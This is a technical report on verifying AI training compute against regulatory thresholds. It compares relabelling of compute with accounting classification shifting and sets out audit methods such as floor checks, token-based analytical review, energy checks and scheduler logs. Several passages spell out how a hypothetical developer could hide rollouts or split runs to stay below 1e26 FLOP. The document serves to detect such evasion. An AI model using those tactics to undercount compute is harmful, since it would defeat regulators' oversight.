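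| Stage of Olmo 3 | Final runs (thousands of GPU-hours) | Development (thousands of GPU-hours) | Development share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 1,285 | 2,790 | 68.5% |
| Later training on selected data, and tests of data mixtures | 62 | 2,419 | 97.5% |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 21 | 278 | 92.9% |
| Fine-tuning on preferences | 2 | 65 | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning: weight updates | 36 | 467 | 92.9% |
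| Reinforcement learning: rollouts | 80 | 830 | 91.3% |
| All stages | 1,485 | 6,850 | 82.2% |

Because development uses so much of the compute, small labelling errors there can have a large effect on the final-run figure. If one in twenty development hours had contributed to the released models, the final-run figure would be 19% too low. The effect is even larger for reinforcement learning, where moving a tenth of the development hours to final runs would more than double the final-run total.

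Ai2 had little reason to distort these numbers, because pre-training the larger model took about 1.2e24 FLOP by the parameter method, far below any threshold in the current laws. The figures are good evidence of how much experimenting a modern model can involve, although a company with different methods or a larger budget might have a very different ratio. Small academic projects can also use more compute for exploration than for their published results. *DeepLoop* (2026), a study of language-model design, used about 3,700 GPU-hours for its main reported results and 7,000 for experiments it left out.

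Development's share of Ai2's compute has risen to 82%. In 2026 Morrison and colleagues gave the earlier share as about 50% of total compute, but the 2025 paper by Morrison and colleagues says that development's environmental impact was about half that of training, or about a third of the two combined. Measured in GPU-hours, development was 680,000 out of 1.65 million, or 41%, so the increase is larger than the 2026 paper suggests.

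Even careful authors differ on which runs count as final training and which as development. The 2025 list of final training runs includes six models that Ai2 trained for internal experiments and never released. These six models accounted for about 9% of the electricity on the list. A test based on what reached a released model would class them as development. Counting them as final runs raised the final-run figure, whereas a developer avoiding a threshold would want it lower.

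### Whether experiments should count

Counting every experiment would weaken the connection between compute and capability. Doing so for Olmo 3 would multiply the total by 5.6 without changing the models. If Ai2 had reached the same final runs with development taking only 41% of compute, as in its earlier project, the total would have been about 2.5 million GPU-hours instead of 8.3 million. A regulator would then see a threefold difference in compute between identical models.

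Casper and colleagues accept that basic research is a grey area but, like Erben and colleagues, worry that exclusions encourage developers to relabel compute. They would count all the compute used in a model's development, including discarded branches, and require an itemised report that an auditor could check. The Olmo 3 figures partly support their concern, since a few mislabelled hours could easily go unnoticed under a label that legitimately covers 82% of the total.

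A threshold should count only work whose weights or data reached the model, because it is meant to indicate what that model can do. But developers should report development compute alongside that count. Morrison and colleagues recommend publishing at least a multiplier, the ratio of development to final-run compute. This would help readers understand a figure like DeepSeek's, but it would be a poor way to detect mislabelling. Ai2's multiplier went from about 0.7 to 4.6 between the two papers, so an outsider would not know what value to expect.

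A list of the largest experiments that records what happened to each one's weights and data would be more useful. At 40% utilisation, a run of 1e24 FLOP takes about 694,000 accelerator-hours. The invented developer's 350 million hours of research and evaluation could contain at most 504 such runs, and probably far fewer, since much of the time goes to small jobs. The January run would be near the top of the list. The developer could keep it off the list by splitting it into 21 jobs of less than 1e24 FLOP, each starting from the previous job's checkpoint, so jobs linked in this way would have to count as one run.

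## What accounting research shows about moving costs between categories

Classification shifting, the best-studied parallel to relabelling compute, means moving an amount from one line of a financial statement to another without changing the total. A company that does this can report its profit correctly while misstating the costs used to calculate it. Similarly, the invented developer's total of 876 million accelerator-hours is correct whether it books its rollouts as training or as inference.

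*Earnings Management Using Classification Shifting* (McVay, 2006) cites the case of the food company Borden. The US Securities and Exchange Commission determined that Borden had put $192 million of marketing expenses into a restructuring charge. Investors often disregard such charges because they don't expect them to recur, so Borden's ordinary business looked more profitable than it was. Regulators seldom document a case this clearly, so researchers have mostly had to look for signs of shifting in the accounts of thousands of companies.

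### Predicting a company's ordinary profit

McVay tested whether US companies move everyday running costs into special items, which are charges for unusual or infrequent events such as restructurings and write-offs. Her sample had 76,901 company-years (one company's accounts for one year) from 1989 to 2003. She measured profit before special items as core earnings:

core earnings = (sales − cost of goods sold − selling, general and administrative expenses) / sales

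The costs in this formula exclude depreciation. McVay predicted each company's core earnings from its core earnings the year before, its sales growth, the ratio of its sales to its operating assets, and its accruals in both years. Accruals are the part of profit that has not yet turned into cash, such as sales customers have not yet paid for. She fitted the model separately for each industry and year, using the other companies in the group, and it typically explained about 78% of the variation in core earnings.

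Unexpected core earnings are reported core earnings minus predicted core earnings. If managers hide running costs in special items, companies with larger special items should have higher unexpected core earnings. McVay found that unexpected core earnings were $2.20 higher for every $100 of special items. At that rate, a company with $100 million of special items would have shifted about $2.2 million of running costs.

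A restructuring can also make a company more efficient, which would raise core earnings without any mislabelling. McVay therefore checked the following year, because an efficiency gain should last, while a hidden running cost should reappear. Core earnings then fell, relative to the prediction, by $1.00 per $100 of the earlier special items. The fall was $2.60 at companies with no special items in the second year and about zero at companies that had them. This is consistent with managers using new special items to hide the same costs again.

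Companies shifted more costs when their managers had more to gain. McVay estimated that shifted costs made up 16.2% of special items at highly valued companies that only just met analysts' profit forecasts.

None of these averages can show whether a particular company shifted its costs. Unexpected core earnings varied with a standard deviation of 14.8% of sales. The effect in the example above is 0.22% of sales, which would be too small to detect in one company's accounts.

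### The dispute over accruals

McVay's prediction uses the current year's accruals, and special items are partly made up of accruals. She discusses this weakness at length.

If the company in the example wrote off $100 million of equipment, its profit would fall without any cash being used, so accruals would fall by $100 million. The typical regression lowers predicted core earnings by 18 cents for each dollar of lower accruals, so the prediction would fall by $18 million. That adjustment is right only if write-offs are as closely tied to poor trading as other accruals are. If the correct adjustment were $15.8 million, the company would appear to have $2.2 million of unexpected core earnings even though nobody had moved a cost. An error of about one-eighth in the adjustment could therefore produce the whole effect.

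McVay repeated the tests with different treatments of accruals, and on 190 company-years of large companies whose filings she had read. For these, she separated charges that could plausibly include running costs, such as merger expenses, from charges that could not, such as a loss on selling an asset. The table shows the difference between actual and predicted core earnings, in dollars per $100 of special items. Shifting should produce a positive number in the same year and a negative one in the next.

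| Treatment of accruals | All companies, same year | All companies, next year | 190 checked cases, same year | 190 checked cases, next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Included in full | +2.2 | −1.0 | +26.8 | −13.2 |
| Estimated special-item part removed | −3.2 | +1.0 | +19.8 | −13.3 |
| Left out | −17.4 | +6.0 | +9.2 | −26.3 |

*For the checked cases, the figures cover only charges that could plausibly absorb running costs.*

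In the full sample, the result reverses when accruals are left out of the prediction. According to McVay, this happens because companies with large special items are usually doing badly, and the prediction cannot account for that without accruals. When she left accruals out but looked separately at companies with non-negative core earnings, the estimate was positive again, at $4.10 per $100. The checked cases all have the expected signs, although the +9.2 is only weakly significant. They are better evidence than the full sample, but they come from a small group of large companies and depend on how McVay sorted the charges.

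Barua and Cready, in the subtitle of *Classification Shifting and Special Items*, ask whether the evidence might be "a research design consequence". Fan, Barua and colleagues (2010), in *Managing Earnings Using Classification Shifting*, used quarterly accounts and left current accruals out of the prediction. They still found shifting, mainly in the fourth quarter, and more of it where companies had little room left to manipulate accruals. *Classification Shifting*, a conference paper on better prediction models, considers another explanation, that struggling companies really do cut spending for a year. It controls for such cuts and still finds evidence of shifting.

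McVay assumed that companies could not hide running costs in write-offs of goodwill (the premium paid when buying another company). But *Do financially distressed firms misclassify core expenses*, which applies her method to US companies from 1989 to 2010, lists these write-offs among the places where distressed companies hide such costs. Either managers have more freedom with goodwill write-offs than McVay assumed, or her method sometimes produces false signs of shifting when a company is in financial distress. Barua, Lin and Sbaraglia (2010), in *Earnings management using discontinued operations*, found a similar pattern in another line of the accounts, the results of businesses that a company is closing or selling. Some companies probably shift costs, but the typical amount is much less certain.

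### Research spending at a Chinese tax threshold

A study of Chinese tax records is closer to the problem of compute thresholds, because it concerns research spending and a fixed cutoff. China's InnoCom programme offers a corporate tax rate of 15% instead of the standard 25%. From 2008, a company with sales above 200 million yuan had to spend at least 3% of sales on research and development to qualify. The minimum was 4% for medium-sized companies and 6% for those with sales under 50 million yuan. Companies also had to employ enough graduates and sell enough high-tech products. A large company that spent 2.9% of sales on research paid the standard rate on all its profit.

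Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, analysed about 1.2 million company-years of tax data from 2008 to 2011. They found bunching, an unusual concentration of companies at or just past a threshold. Each size group bunched at its own threshold and not at the other groups' thresholds. Large foreign-owned companies, which had other tax breaks until 2008, showed no clear bunching before the reform but bunched at 3% afterwards. Together, these comparisons are strong evidence that the tax rule caused the bunching.

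Chen and colleagues estimated how much the programme raised reported research spending. They fitted a smooth curve to the companies further from the threshold and used it to infer what those near the threshold would have reported without the programme. In 2011, large companies near the threshold reported about 25% more research spending than the curve implied.

Bunching alone cannot show whether those companies did more research or only reported more. Chinese accounting rules help distinguish the two because they place research and development within administrative expenses, alongside items such as office equipment and managers' travel. If companies were relabelling these other costs as research, the rest of the category should shrink at the threshold. At large companies it dropped by 0.8% of sales, about a quarter of the research spending they needed to qualify. A company with sales of 1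 billion yuan needed 30 million yuan of research, so the average drop would fit one that spent 22 million and relabelled another 8 million.

Part of the drop may have innocent explanations. Companies may have moved real resources from administration into research, or recorded research more carefully once it affected their tax. Companies also choose whether to take part, and those that do may differ from the rest in other ways. Chen and colleagues found no similar drop when they tested companies against the thresholds for a different size group, and no sign that companies had manipulated their sales or other expenses. These checks make relabelling the most likely explanation for most of the drop, but tax records cannot show what any individual payment was for.

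Chen and colleagues then built a model in which companies can respond by doing research, relabelling, or both, and fitted it to large companies, which account for most research spending. In the model, relabelling accounts for an average of 24.2% of the research reported by companies that responded to the programme, ranging from 4.3% at the tenth percentile to 42.3% at the ninetieth. Real research also rose, by 16.4% at the median company. When the researchers assumed that a quarter of the drop in administrative expenses was genuine, their other main estimates barely changed.

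The model also implies that relabelling a small share of research is easy, but that relabelling more quickly becomes much harder. One reason is that companies have to apply for the lower tax rate and pass a special audit, so officials can concentrate on a limited number of claims. With compute thresholds, by contrast, the companies most worth checking may never contact the regulator.

### Research labels in the United States

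American companies can gain a tax credit by labelling costs as research. In *Limits of tax regulation*, Laplante, Skaife and colleagues (2019) studied companies that use ambiguities in tax reporting to classify indirect costs as research. A one-standard-deviation increase in their measure of this practice was associated with a 1.7% reduction in the effective tax rate reported in companies' accounts and a 1.5% reduction in the rate based on cash taxes paid.

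The same companies also recorded larger liabilities for uncertain tax benefits, which US accounting rules require when the tax authority might reject a claim. The liability is useful evidence because it reflects the company's own assessment of how doubtful its tax positions are. Compute rules have no equivalent requirement for developers to report how many FLOP depend on a debatable label.

Investors can also give managers a reason to describe ordinary costs as research, because they tend to value research spending more highly than other operating expenses (Shen, 2013). *The Impact of R&D Classification Shifting in High-Technology Industries*, a Berkeley thesis, examines how companies move costs from cost of sales to research, which raises gross profit. A journal article with the same title, using data from 1988 to 2012, found that companies doing this were more likely to meet benchmarks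 for gross margin and later had lower research productivity and stock returns.

An analyst who applied this last method to an AI developer could reach the wrong conclusion. If the invented developer moved its rollouts from cost of revenue to research and development, the change would look like the shifting the thesis describes, even though it would correct an error.

### Mischarged government contracts

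Researchers doing statistical studies have to infer what a cost was for, but auditors of US government contracts can check directly, because the government's payment often depends on which contract a company charges.

Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government pays the contractor's allowable costs, usually with a fee on top. Under a fixed-price contract, it pays an agreed sum and the contractor bears any overrun. A company with both kinds of contract has a reason to charge fixed-price work to the cost-reimbursement contract. If an engineer spends 25 hours of a 40-hour week on the fixed-price job but records 10 of them under the cost-reimbursement contract, the government pays for 10 hours it should not, even though the payroll total is correct. A company can do the same with materials by buying parts for one contract and using them on another.

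A contractor can also move an overrun into a general account. In 1985, a federal grand jury indicted General Dynamics and four current or former executives over a prototype anti-aircraft gun. Prosecutors alleged that the company had charged excess costs on a fixed-price Army contract to its accounts for research and for preparing bids, which the government partly reimbursed. The Justice Department dropped the charges in 1987, after reviewing documents that suggested the contract was more flexible than prosecutors had thought. It was clear where the company had booked the costs, but whether they belonged there depended on the wording of the contract. A dispute over rollouts under the American state laws could likewise depend on the wording of the definition.

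The Defense Contract Audit Agency, which audits military contractors, uses floor checks to test labour charges. Auditors arrive without notice, find a sample of employees and ask what they are working on and which contract they are charging. They compare the answers with the timesheets and later with the payroll records. The method works because auditors see the work before anyone has had time to adjust the record, so it can't show what an employee was doing months earlier.

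A regulator could adapt the floor check to a cluster by choosing chips at random moments and examining the jobs running on them. In the invented fleet, 83.3 million of the 350 million hours labelled inference are really rollouts, a share of 23.8%. The chance that *n* independent checks within that label would all miss them is:

(1 − 0.238)ⁿ

With 11 checks, the chance that all of them miss is about 5%. The inspector has to sample chip-hours instead of jobs, because a random sample of jobs would contain mostly small ones. The inspector would also have to work out what each job was doing, which is harder than asking an engineer, and do the checks while the rollouts were running.

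Auditors also review the systems that produce the charges. They check whether employees record their own time daily, whether a supervisor approves it, and whether corrections keep the original entry visible and give a reason. An employee who signs a false timesheet can be asked to explain it, but a compute job may be charged to its script's default account without anyone having chosen that account. A developer could copy the contractors' practice by requiring a named person to confirm the label on each very large job.

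Auditors separately review adjusting entries, which move a cost after it was first recorded. They look for transfers that lack an explanation or that cluster around the time a contract runs out of money. For compute, the equivalent warning sign would be a series of transfers out of the training account as its running total approached 1e26 FLOP. A late transfer can also be correct, as when the invented developer transferred its January research run after a product team adopted it. An auditor would therefore compare the date and direction of each transfer with what happened to the weights.

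### Looking for the same patterns in compute

A developer avoiding a duty would want to report less than the threshold, so bunching would appear just below 1e26 FLOP. The Chinese study had hundreds of thousands of companies each year, while only a few developers train models of this size. Suppose a regulator knew of ten models between 8e25 and 1.25e26 FLOP, and that without the threshold each was equally likely to fall on either side of 1e26. The chance of eight or more falling below 1e26 would still be 5.5%. Ten developers would have to disclose their totals before anyone could run even this weak test.

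Bunching below the threshold could also reflect real reductions in compute. A developer may stop a run early or plan a smaller model to avoid the duties, just as some Chinese companies really did increase their research. The law allows this, and the reported figure would be accurate.

In China, the fall in other administrative expenses helped distinguish relabelling from real research. The same test is weaker for a fleet of fixed size, because its hours add up to the same total either way. Suppose the invented developer had booked its rollouts as training one year and as inference the next, with no other change. Training would fall from 145.8 million hours to 62.5 million, and inference would rise from 266.7 million to 350 million. If the developer had instead stopped doing reinforcement learning and used the chips to serve more customers, both figures would change by the same amounts. An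 analyst would need other evidence, such as growth in customer use, to tell the two cases apart.

McVay's check for a reversal suggests another test. A developer that openly trains its next model with 5e26 FLOP no longer gains anything by keeping rollouts out of the total. If it then starts counting them, their share of its reported training compute will jump. But reinforcement learning has grown so quickly that a real change in method could cause the same jump. A compute analyst would also have less data than McVay, who had more than a decade of accounts and required at least 15 companies in each industry and year. The analyst might have two or three models from one developer, each trained differently.

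The lack of standard categories is another difficulty, and it may encourage shifting. Zalata and Roberts (2017), in *Managing earnings using classification shifting*, report more misclassification by UK companies after they adopted international accounting standards, which regulate the disclosure of non-recurring items less closely than the earlier UK rules did. No compute rule defines as much as even these looser standards do. One developer's "research" account may include synthetic data generation while another's does not, and either company may reorganise its accounts between models. An analyst would have to check whether the training account still covered the same work before treating a drop in training hours as suspicious.

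## Comparing reported training compute with total spending and capacity

Someone who cannot see the invented developer's job records can still check whether 9e25 FLOP is plausible for a company with 100,000 accelerators and a $1.75 billion compute bill. Auditors call this analytical review. They use one set of figures to predict another, and look further when the gap is large.

### How auditors set up the test

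FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 520* (2009), an older British and Irish edition of the international standard on analytical review, uses an apartment building as an example. If the building has 100 apartments at $1,000 a month and is 95% occupied, the year's rent should come to about $1.14 million. An auditor who finds $900,000 in the accounts knows, even before reading the leases, that the difference needs explaining.

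The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors of US public companies, has a similar standard, *AS 2305*. Under it, the auditor forms an expectation from a relationship that ought to hold, such as the one between payroll and headcount, and decides how large a difference from that expectation she can accept without investigating. If the actual difference is larger, she asks management about it and ordinarily looks for other evidence to support the answer.

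The acceptable difference depends mainly on how large an error must be to matter. *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), from the Australian standard-setter AUASB, describes a proposed revision of the international standard that would cap the difference at performance materiality. Auditors set that amount below the size of error that would mislead an investor, to leave room for errors they don't find.

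A sensible limit on the error in a compute report is the distance from the reported total to the next threshold. The invented developer reported 9e25 FLOP, so if it omitted 1e25, its true total would be at the American states' threshold of 1e26. At the rollouts' 10% utilisation, 1e25 FLOP takes 27.8 million accelerator-hours. Pre-training at 40% utilisation would take 6.9 million, less than 1% of the fleet's accelerator-hours for the year. If the developer had reported 5e25 FLOP, the omission would have had to be five times as large for the true total to reach the threshold.

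The more precise the auditor's expectation, the smaller the gap she can detect. Monthly figures generally work better than annual ones, and figures for one line of business better than company-wide totals, because errors in a broad total can cancel out. The relationship she uses to form the expectation also has to be stable. The FRC guidance contrasts gross margins, which tend to be consistent from year to year, with discretionary spending such as research, so an AI developer's division of its research compute may be hard to predict.

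Analytical review is also weak against deliberate deception, because managers who can override a company's controls can adjust the related figures so that the expected relationship still appears to hold. The PCAOB therefore considers these tests poorly suited to detecting fraud when auditors use them alone.

### Epoch AI's spending ratios

The obvious ratio to test is the share of research and development compute that goes to final training runs. Denain and Wu estimated it for three companies. Their figures for OpenAI come from an earlier Epoch AI study. For the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, they took research compute spending from documents the companies published before their January 2026 listings in Hong Kong. The last column is the product of the two before it.

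| Company | Spending period | Research and development compute | Share on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

The companies did not disclose what their final runs cost, so Denain and Wu estimated it. They estimated the training FLOP for each released model, divided by the chip's peak speed and an assumed utilisation to get chip-hours, and multiplied by an assumed rental price. They counted a base model only once if the company also released a fine-tuned version.

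A company pays for a model's compute months before releasing the model, so Denain and Wu set the release window one quarter later than the spending window. They matched MiniMax's spending with the models it released in 2025, and Z.ai's with those it released from October 2024 to September 2025. The ratio depends on the length of this delay. If a company's compute spending doubles every year, moving the spending window by one quarter changes total spending by about 19%.

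The assumed prices and utilisation have a larger effect. At $1.50 an hour and 35% utilisation, a pre-training run costs about a fifth as much as it does at $3.00 and 15%. Denain and Wu used these values as the 10th and 90th percentiles for price and utilisation in 50,000 simulations. With those settings, price and pre-training utilisation alone produce a 90% interval from about half to about twice the central estimate. Each simulation used the same price and utilisation for every model, so errors in one model's cost did not cancel errors in another's.

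MiniMax's high ratio depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, and the company disclosed too little about it to calculate its training compute precisely. Denain and Wu put the cost at $18 million, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million. They consider this reasonable partly because Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's ratio falls to 12.2%, with an interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. That figure is too low because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo.

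Z.ai's ratio may be too high for a different reason. The $216 million covers fees for rented computing but not the cost of research hardware the company owns. Its disclosures suggest it mainly rents compute, so the error is probably modest.

All three ratios measure dollars, and a share of spending can differ from a share of FLOP. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs because they involve more failed jobs, debugging and waiting. If final runs take 10% of the spending and achieve 40% utilisation, while everything else achieves 20%, final runs perform about 18% of the operations. A regulator who applied the 10% to an estimate of the company's total FLOP would underestimate the compute used in final runs by nearly half.

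An auditor would also want a reason to expect a particular ratio at a given company. Denain and Wu consider whether companies behind the frontier spend a larger share on final runs because they can copy what already works and so need fewer experiments. MiniMax fits this explanation, but Z.ai is also behind the frontier and its ratio is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu think that three companies with wide margins of error are too little evidence to settle the question.

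They hoped that stock market listings by OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic would provide better data. Tom's Hardware used Anthropic's filing to derive a figure of $5.93 billion for half a year of training, research and internal use. The hypothetical developer's $167 million of rollouts would be less than 3% of that. No plausible improvement in the ratio would make an omission of that size noticeable at such a large company.

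### The fleet's ratios

The invented developer reports 62.5 million of its 876 million accelerator-hours as training, or 7.1%. Including the rollouts raises the figure to 145.8 million hours, or 16.6%. Neither percentage is directly comparable with Denain and Wu's ratios, because those ratios leave out the compute used to serve customers.

If all idle time counts as research, the developer's books show 526 million hours of research and development, of which training is 11.9%. Counting the rollouts as training instead of inference raises the total to 609.3 million hours and training's share to 23.9%. The false share of 11.9% is almost the same as Z.ai's, and the true share of 23.9% is slightly above MiniMax's, which is the highest of the three. An analyst looking for unusual ratios would therefore be more likely to question an honest report from this developer than a misleading one.

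Adding the rollouts multiplies training hours by 2.3. The highest published ratio is 2.4 times the lowest, so a company with accurate books could differ from another by as much as it would if it had omitted the rollouts. The developer might also publish its FLOP total without its utilisation, which would make the hours harder for an outsider to estimate. At the 15% to 35% utilisation that Denain and Wu assume for pre-training, 9e25 FLOP could have taken between 71 million and 167 million hours, a range wider than the 83.3 million hours of rollouts.

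Capacity is a more reliable check on small developers. Erben and colleagues suggest estimating an upper limit on a developer's training compute by multiplying the peak speed of all its chips by the time available and an assumed utilisation. Even at 60% utilisation, a company with only 5,000 accelerators like the invented fleet's could perform only 9.5e25 FLOP in a year. It could not have crossed the 1e26 threshold unless it had rented more chips elsewhere or trained for longer than a year.

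The same calculation provides little evidence about the invented developer. At 40% utilisation, its fleet could perform 1.26e27 FLOP in a year and could reach 1e26 in about 29 days. That annual limit is more than ten times the true training total, so the reported figure and the omitted rollouts together fit well within it.

### Inference hours and tokens served

A narrower test compares the hours booked as inference with the number of tokens customers received. Strauss and O'Reilly want companies to publish token counts for investors, and those counts would also help with this test.

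Suppose the invented developer serves a model with 100 billion active parameters. Writing a token takes about 2e11 FLOP, so a chip with a peak of 1e15 FLOP per second and 10% utilisation writes 500 tokens a second, or 1.8 million an hour. If customers received 480 trillion tokens during the year, the expected serving time is:

480 trillion / 1.8 million = 266.7 million accelerator-hours

The books show 350 million, leaving 83.3 million hours to explain. This gap is three times the 27.8 million hours that the developer could omit before reaching the threshold, so an auditor should investigate it. But the expected serving time depends directly on the estimate of hours per token:

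| Possible error in hours per token | Expected serving hours (millions) | Hours left to explain (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 267 | 83 |
| 10% either way | 240 to 293 | 57 to 110 |
| 20% either way | 213 to 320 | 30 to 137 |
| 31% either way | 184 to 349 | 1 to 166 |
| 50% either way | 133 to 400 | None to 217 |

The unexplained hours would still exceed the auditor's limit with an error of up to 20%, but an error of 31% could almost eliminate the gap. Finding a smaller omission that just reaches the threshold would require an estimate accurate to about 10%.

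An outsider is unlikely to achieve that. If utilisation is anywhere from 5% to 20%, the range Denain and Wu use in their main text for reinforcement learning, the expected serving time runs from 133 million to 533 million hours. The mix of long prompts and long answers also matters, because a chip can read a customer's prompt much faster than it can write an answer. Some models write thousands of tokens of reasoning that customers never see, and a public count that left those out would make the serving machines look much slower than they were.

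An auditor inside the company could measure the speed by running the serving software on a few machines with a typical mix of requests. She should not calculate it by dividing the 480 trillion tokens by the 350 million booked hours. Those hours would already include the rollout time, so the result would be a slower speed, 1.37 million tokens an hour, that predicts exactly 350 million hours of serving. Auditors call this circular auditing, and a June 2024 proposal summarised in PCAOB's *Substantive Analytical Procedures* would prohibit building an expectation from the company's own figure.

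Monthly data would make the test much stronger. Suppose the rollouts took place over four months, during which customers received a third of the year's tokens. Serving those customers should have taken 88.9 million hours, but the inference account would contain 172.2 million. To explain the difference, actual hours per token would have to be 94% higher than estimated, compared with 31% higher when using data for the whole year.

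The auditor could also see the change over time without an outside estimate of speed. The developer would serve 1.8 million tokens for each hour booked as inference in the eight months without rollouts, but about 930,000 in the four months with them. Such a drop could have an ordinary cause, such as a larger model, longer prompts or extra machines held ready for a product launch. Each of these would leave evidence, and the auditor could check whether the model or the mix of requests changed in the same month.

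Staff use of the model could account for some of the gap. At the same speed, 83.3 million hours would produce 150 trillion tokens. Divided among 5,000 employees, that is 82 million tokens per person per day, far more than anyone could read. The figure is less implausible if engineers leave dozens of coding agents (programs in which a model works through a task by itself) running day and night. If employees send their requests through the usual service, its logs should record roughly this many tokens under staff accounts. The auditor could then subtract staff use in the same way as customer use.

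Someone trying to hide the rollouts could add the rollout tokens to the customer count. The hours would then match a total of 630 trillion tokens, but revenue per million tokens would appear to fall from $4.17 to $3.17. Payment records from outside the company would help show whether prices had fallen. But if the extra tokens supposedly went to free users, there would be no payments to check.

### Comparing two estimates of the same run

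Analytical review can also test the reported FLOP total by comparing the hardware-based estimate with the parameter-based one. The two estimates differ by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. Erben and colleagues cite earlier work that found differences of up to a factor of two, and suggest treating a difference of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance.

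A limit of ten would catch only extreme cases. If the invented developer reported its parameters and training tokens correctly, the parameter method would give 9e25 FLOP. The developer could then leave out almost 90% of its training hours before the hardware estimate fell to a tenth of that figure.

Checking the implied utilisation is a stricter test. At 60%, the top of the usual range, 9e25 FLOP takes 41.7 million hours, so a developer that reported far fewer would have to explain its chips' speed. The developer could still hide up to a third of the 62.5 million hours and stay within the usual range. The auditor would also need to know the number format, because falsely claiming to have used 8-bit numbers would double the assumed peak speed and halve the minimum number of hours.

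Neither version of the test detects the rollouts. The developer's parameter estimate covers tokens the model trained on, and its hardware estimate covers hours booked as training. Both come to 9e25 FLOP because they leave out the compute used to generate rollouts. Even if a regulator obtained the complete hardware total of 1.2e26 FLOP, that total would be only 1.33 times the parameter estimate, slightly less than the average gap for models with no known problem.

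The two methods work better when the auditor applies them to each stage of training. The weight updates in the developer's reinforcement learning imply at least 7.5e24 FLOP of generation, or 20.8 million hours at 10% utilisation. The training account records no hours for this generation, while the inference account has 83.3 million more hours than customers could have used. The shortage and the surplus together are much better evidence that rollouts were booked as inference than either is alone.

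Erben and colleagues also propose comparing a model's test results with its reported compute and investigating models that perform unusually well. This could help with spot checks on models reported as far below a threshold. It would be a poor test of the invented developer, because better data or a more efficient training method could easily improve results as much as the missing quarter of its compute would. The comparison would also bring the most suspicion on developers with the best methods.

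### Electricity as a third check

A regulator could also estimate training compute from electricity use. Dividing the energy used for training by the average power of one chip gives accelerator-hours, which go into the hardware formula. Erben and colleagues consider this feasible because the AI Act already requires developers to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption, although the figures would need to be detailed enough.

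Suppose an accelerator in the invented fleet, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws 1.2 kilowatts while training and 0.9 while generating text. The booked training used:

62.5 million hours × 1.2 kilowatts = 75 gigawatt-hours

The rollouts also used 75 gigawatt-hours, since they ran longer at lower power. Leaving them out halves the energy figure but lowers the FLOP figure by only a quarter.

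The electricity meter for the whole site would not expose the omission, because the chips use the same power whatever label their jobs carry. A meter reading is more useful for finding machines that a developer has not declared. An energy figure for one model may not expose the omission either, because the developer may have calculated it by multiplying the hours booked as training by an average power. That figure would repeat any mistake in those hours, so comparing it with the compute report would be another form of circular auditing.

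The comparison is useful when different teams prepare the two figures. Under the PCAOB's standard, one sign of reliable data is that it comes from people who are not responsible for the amount under audit. A sustainability team might include the rollouts in the model's energy use because its own method covers all the machines used in training. It would report 150 gigawatt-hours, and an auditor who assumed 1.2 kilowatts per chip would infer 125 million chip-hours.

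Reaching 9e25 FLOP in that time implies 20% utilisation, which is at the bottom of the usual range, so an outsider might accept it. An auditor who knew that the compliance team had used 40% would see that the two reports could not describe the same set of jobs.

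## Reconstructing training compute from scheduler logs and job metadata

Analytical review can suggest that tens of millions of accelerator-hours are in the wrong account, but it can't identify the jobs that used them. For that, an auditor needs the developer's scheduler log and the files that the jobs read and wrote. With both, she can add up the training compute herself and check the developer's labels.

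### What a scheduler records

SchedMD's *sacct*, the manual page for the command that prints Slurm's job history, lists more than 100 fields. They cover the user, the account, the queue, the priority, the machines and chips the job received, its start and end times, and whether it completed, failed or was cancelled. Slurm has no field for the model that a job trained or ran.

Users control only some of these fields. SchedMD's manual page for *sacctmgr*, the command that edits the job database, lists what people can change after a job has ended.

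| Field | Who sets it | Can the editing command change it after the job ends? |
|---|---|---|
| User, machines, start time | Slurm | No |
| End time | Slurm | Only when repairing a record that Slurm lost track of |
| Number of chips | Slurm | Yes, and the original value is lost |
| Queue and service class | The user asks, and the site's rules decide | No |
| Account | The user, within the site's rules | No, but people can change it after submission |
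| Job name, working directory, submission command | The user | No |
| Comment and workload key (a free-text tag for grouping jobs) | The user | Yes |
| Script and environment settings | Slurm copies them if the site turns this on | No |

The chip count and the start and end times give the accelerator-hours, and these values are usually reliable because Slurm sets them. An exception is the repair of lost records, which changes the end time to the latest of the job's submission, eligibility and start times. That is normally the start time, so a job that ran for three weeks would appear to have lasted no time.

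The workload key is weak evidence because one command can change it on many finished jobs at once. The account is somewhat better evidence because that command can't move a finished job to another account. A late correction therefore has to appear somewhere else, such as in the finance department's books.

Kubernetes, the scheduler on the Shanghai cluster Kalos, organises similar information differently. It runs programs in containers, packages that hold a program and everything it needs. Each container's description lists its software image (the stored copy of that package), its launch command and the number of chips it requested. Teams usually work in separate namespaces, which a company can use as cost centres, and users can attach whatever labels they like. Kubernetes mainly describes the cluster's current state, so deleting a finished job also deletes its description unless the site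 has copied it to another database.

### The records around a job

The software image can help separate jobs that share an account. A rollout server needs commands for loading new weights during training, like those Prime Intellect added, but a server that answers customers has little use for them. An auditor who finds such commands in an image under the serving account has good reason to look further.

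The launch command may not include the useful settings. Slurm stores the full line that the user typed, but that could be little more than the name of the script that contains them.

Users can also tell Slurm to start one job only after another has finished, which suggests that the second job needs the first one's output. But SchedMD explains that Slurm removes the dependency once the first job finishes. A record of it survives only if the user typed it on the command line or the site stored the script.

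Many teams use an experiment tracker, software that saves each run's settings, starting checkpoint, datasets and results. The training program also writes its own log. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* used such logs to find the first and last training step of each attempt at two large models. Step numbers are useful because a long run usually appears in the scheduler as several jobs. Fewer than 5% of jobs on the Shanghai clusters lasted more than a day, which the study attributes to frequent failures during pre-training. If one job stops at step 10,000 and another starts at step 9,000 with the same settings, they are probably parts of one run in which the developer repeated 1,000 steps.

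File paths connect jobs with different labels when one job writes a checkpoint or dataset and another reads it. This link easily breaks when people move or rename files. A fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file's contents, is more durable because identical copies have the same fingerprint wherever they are stored.

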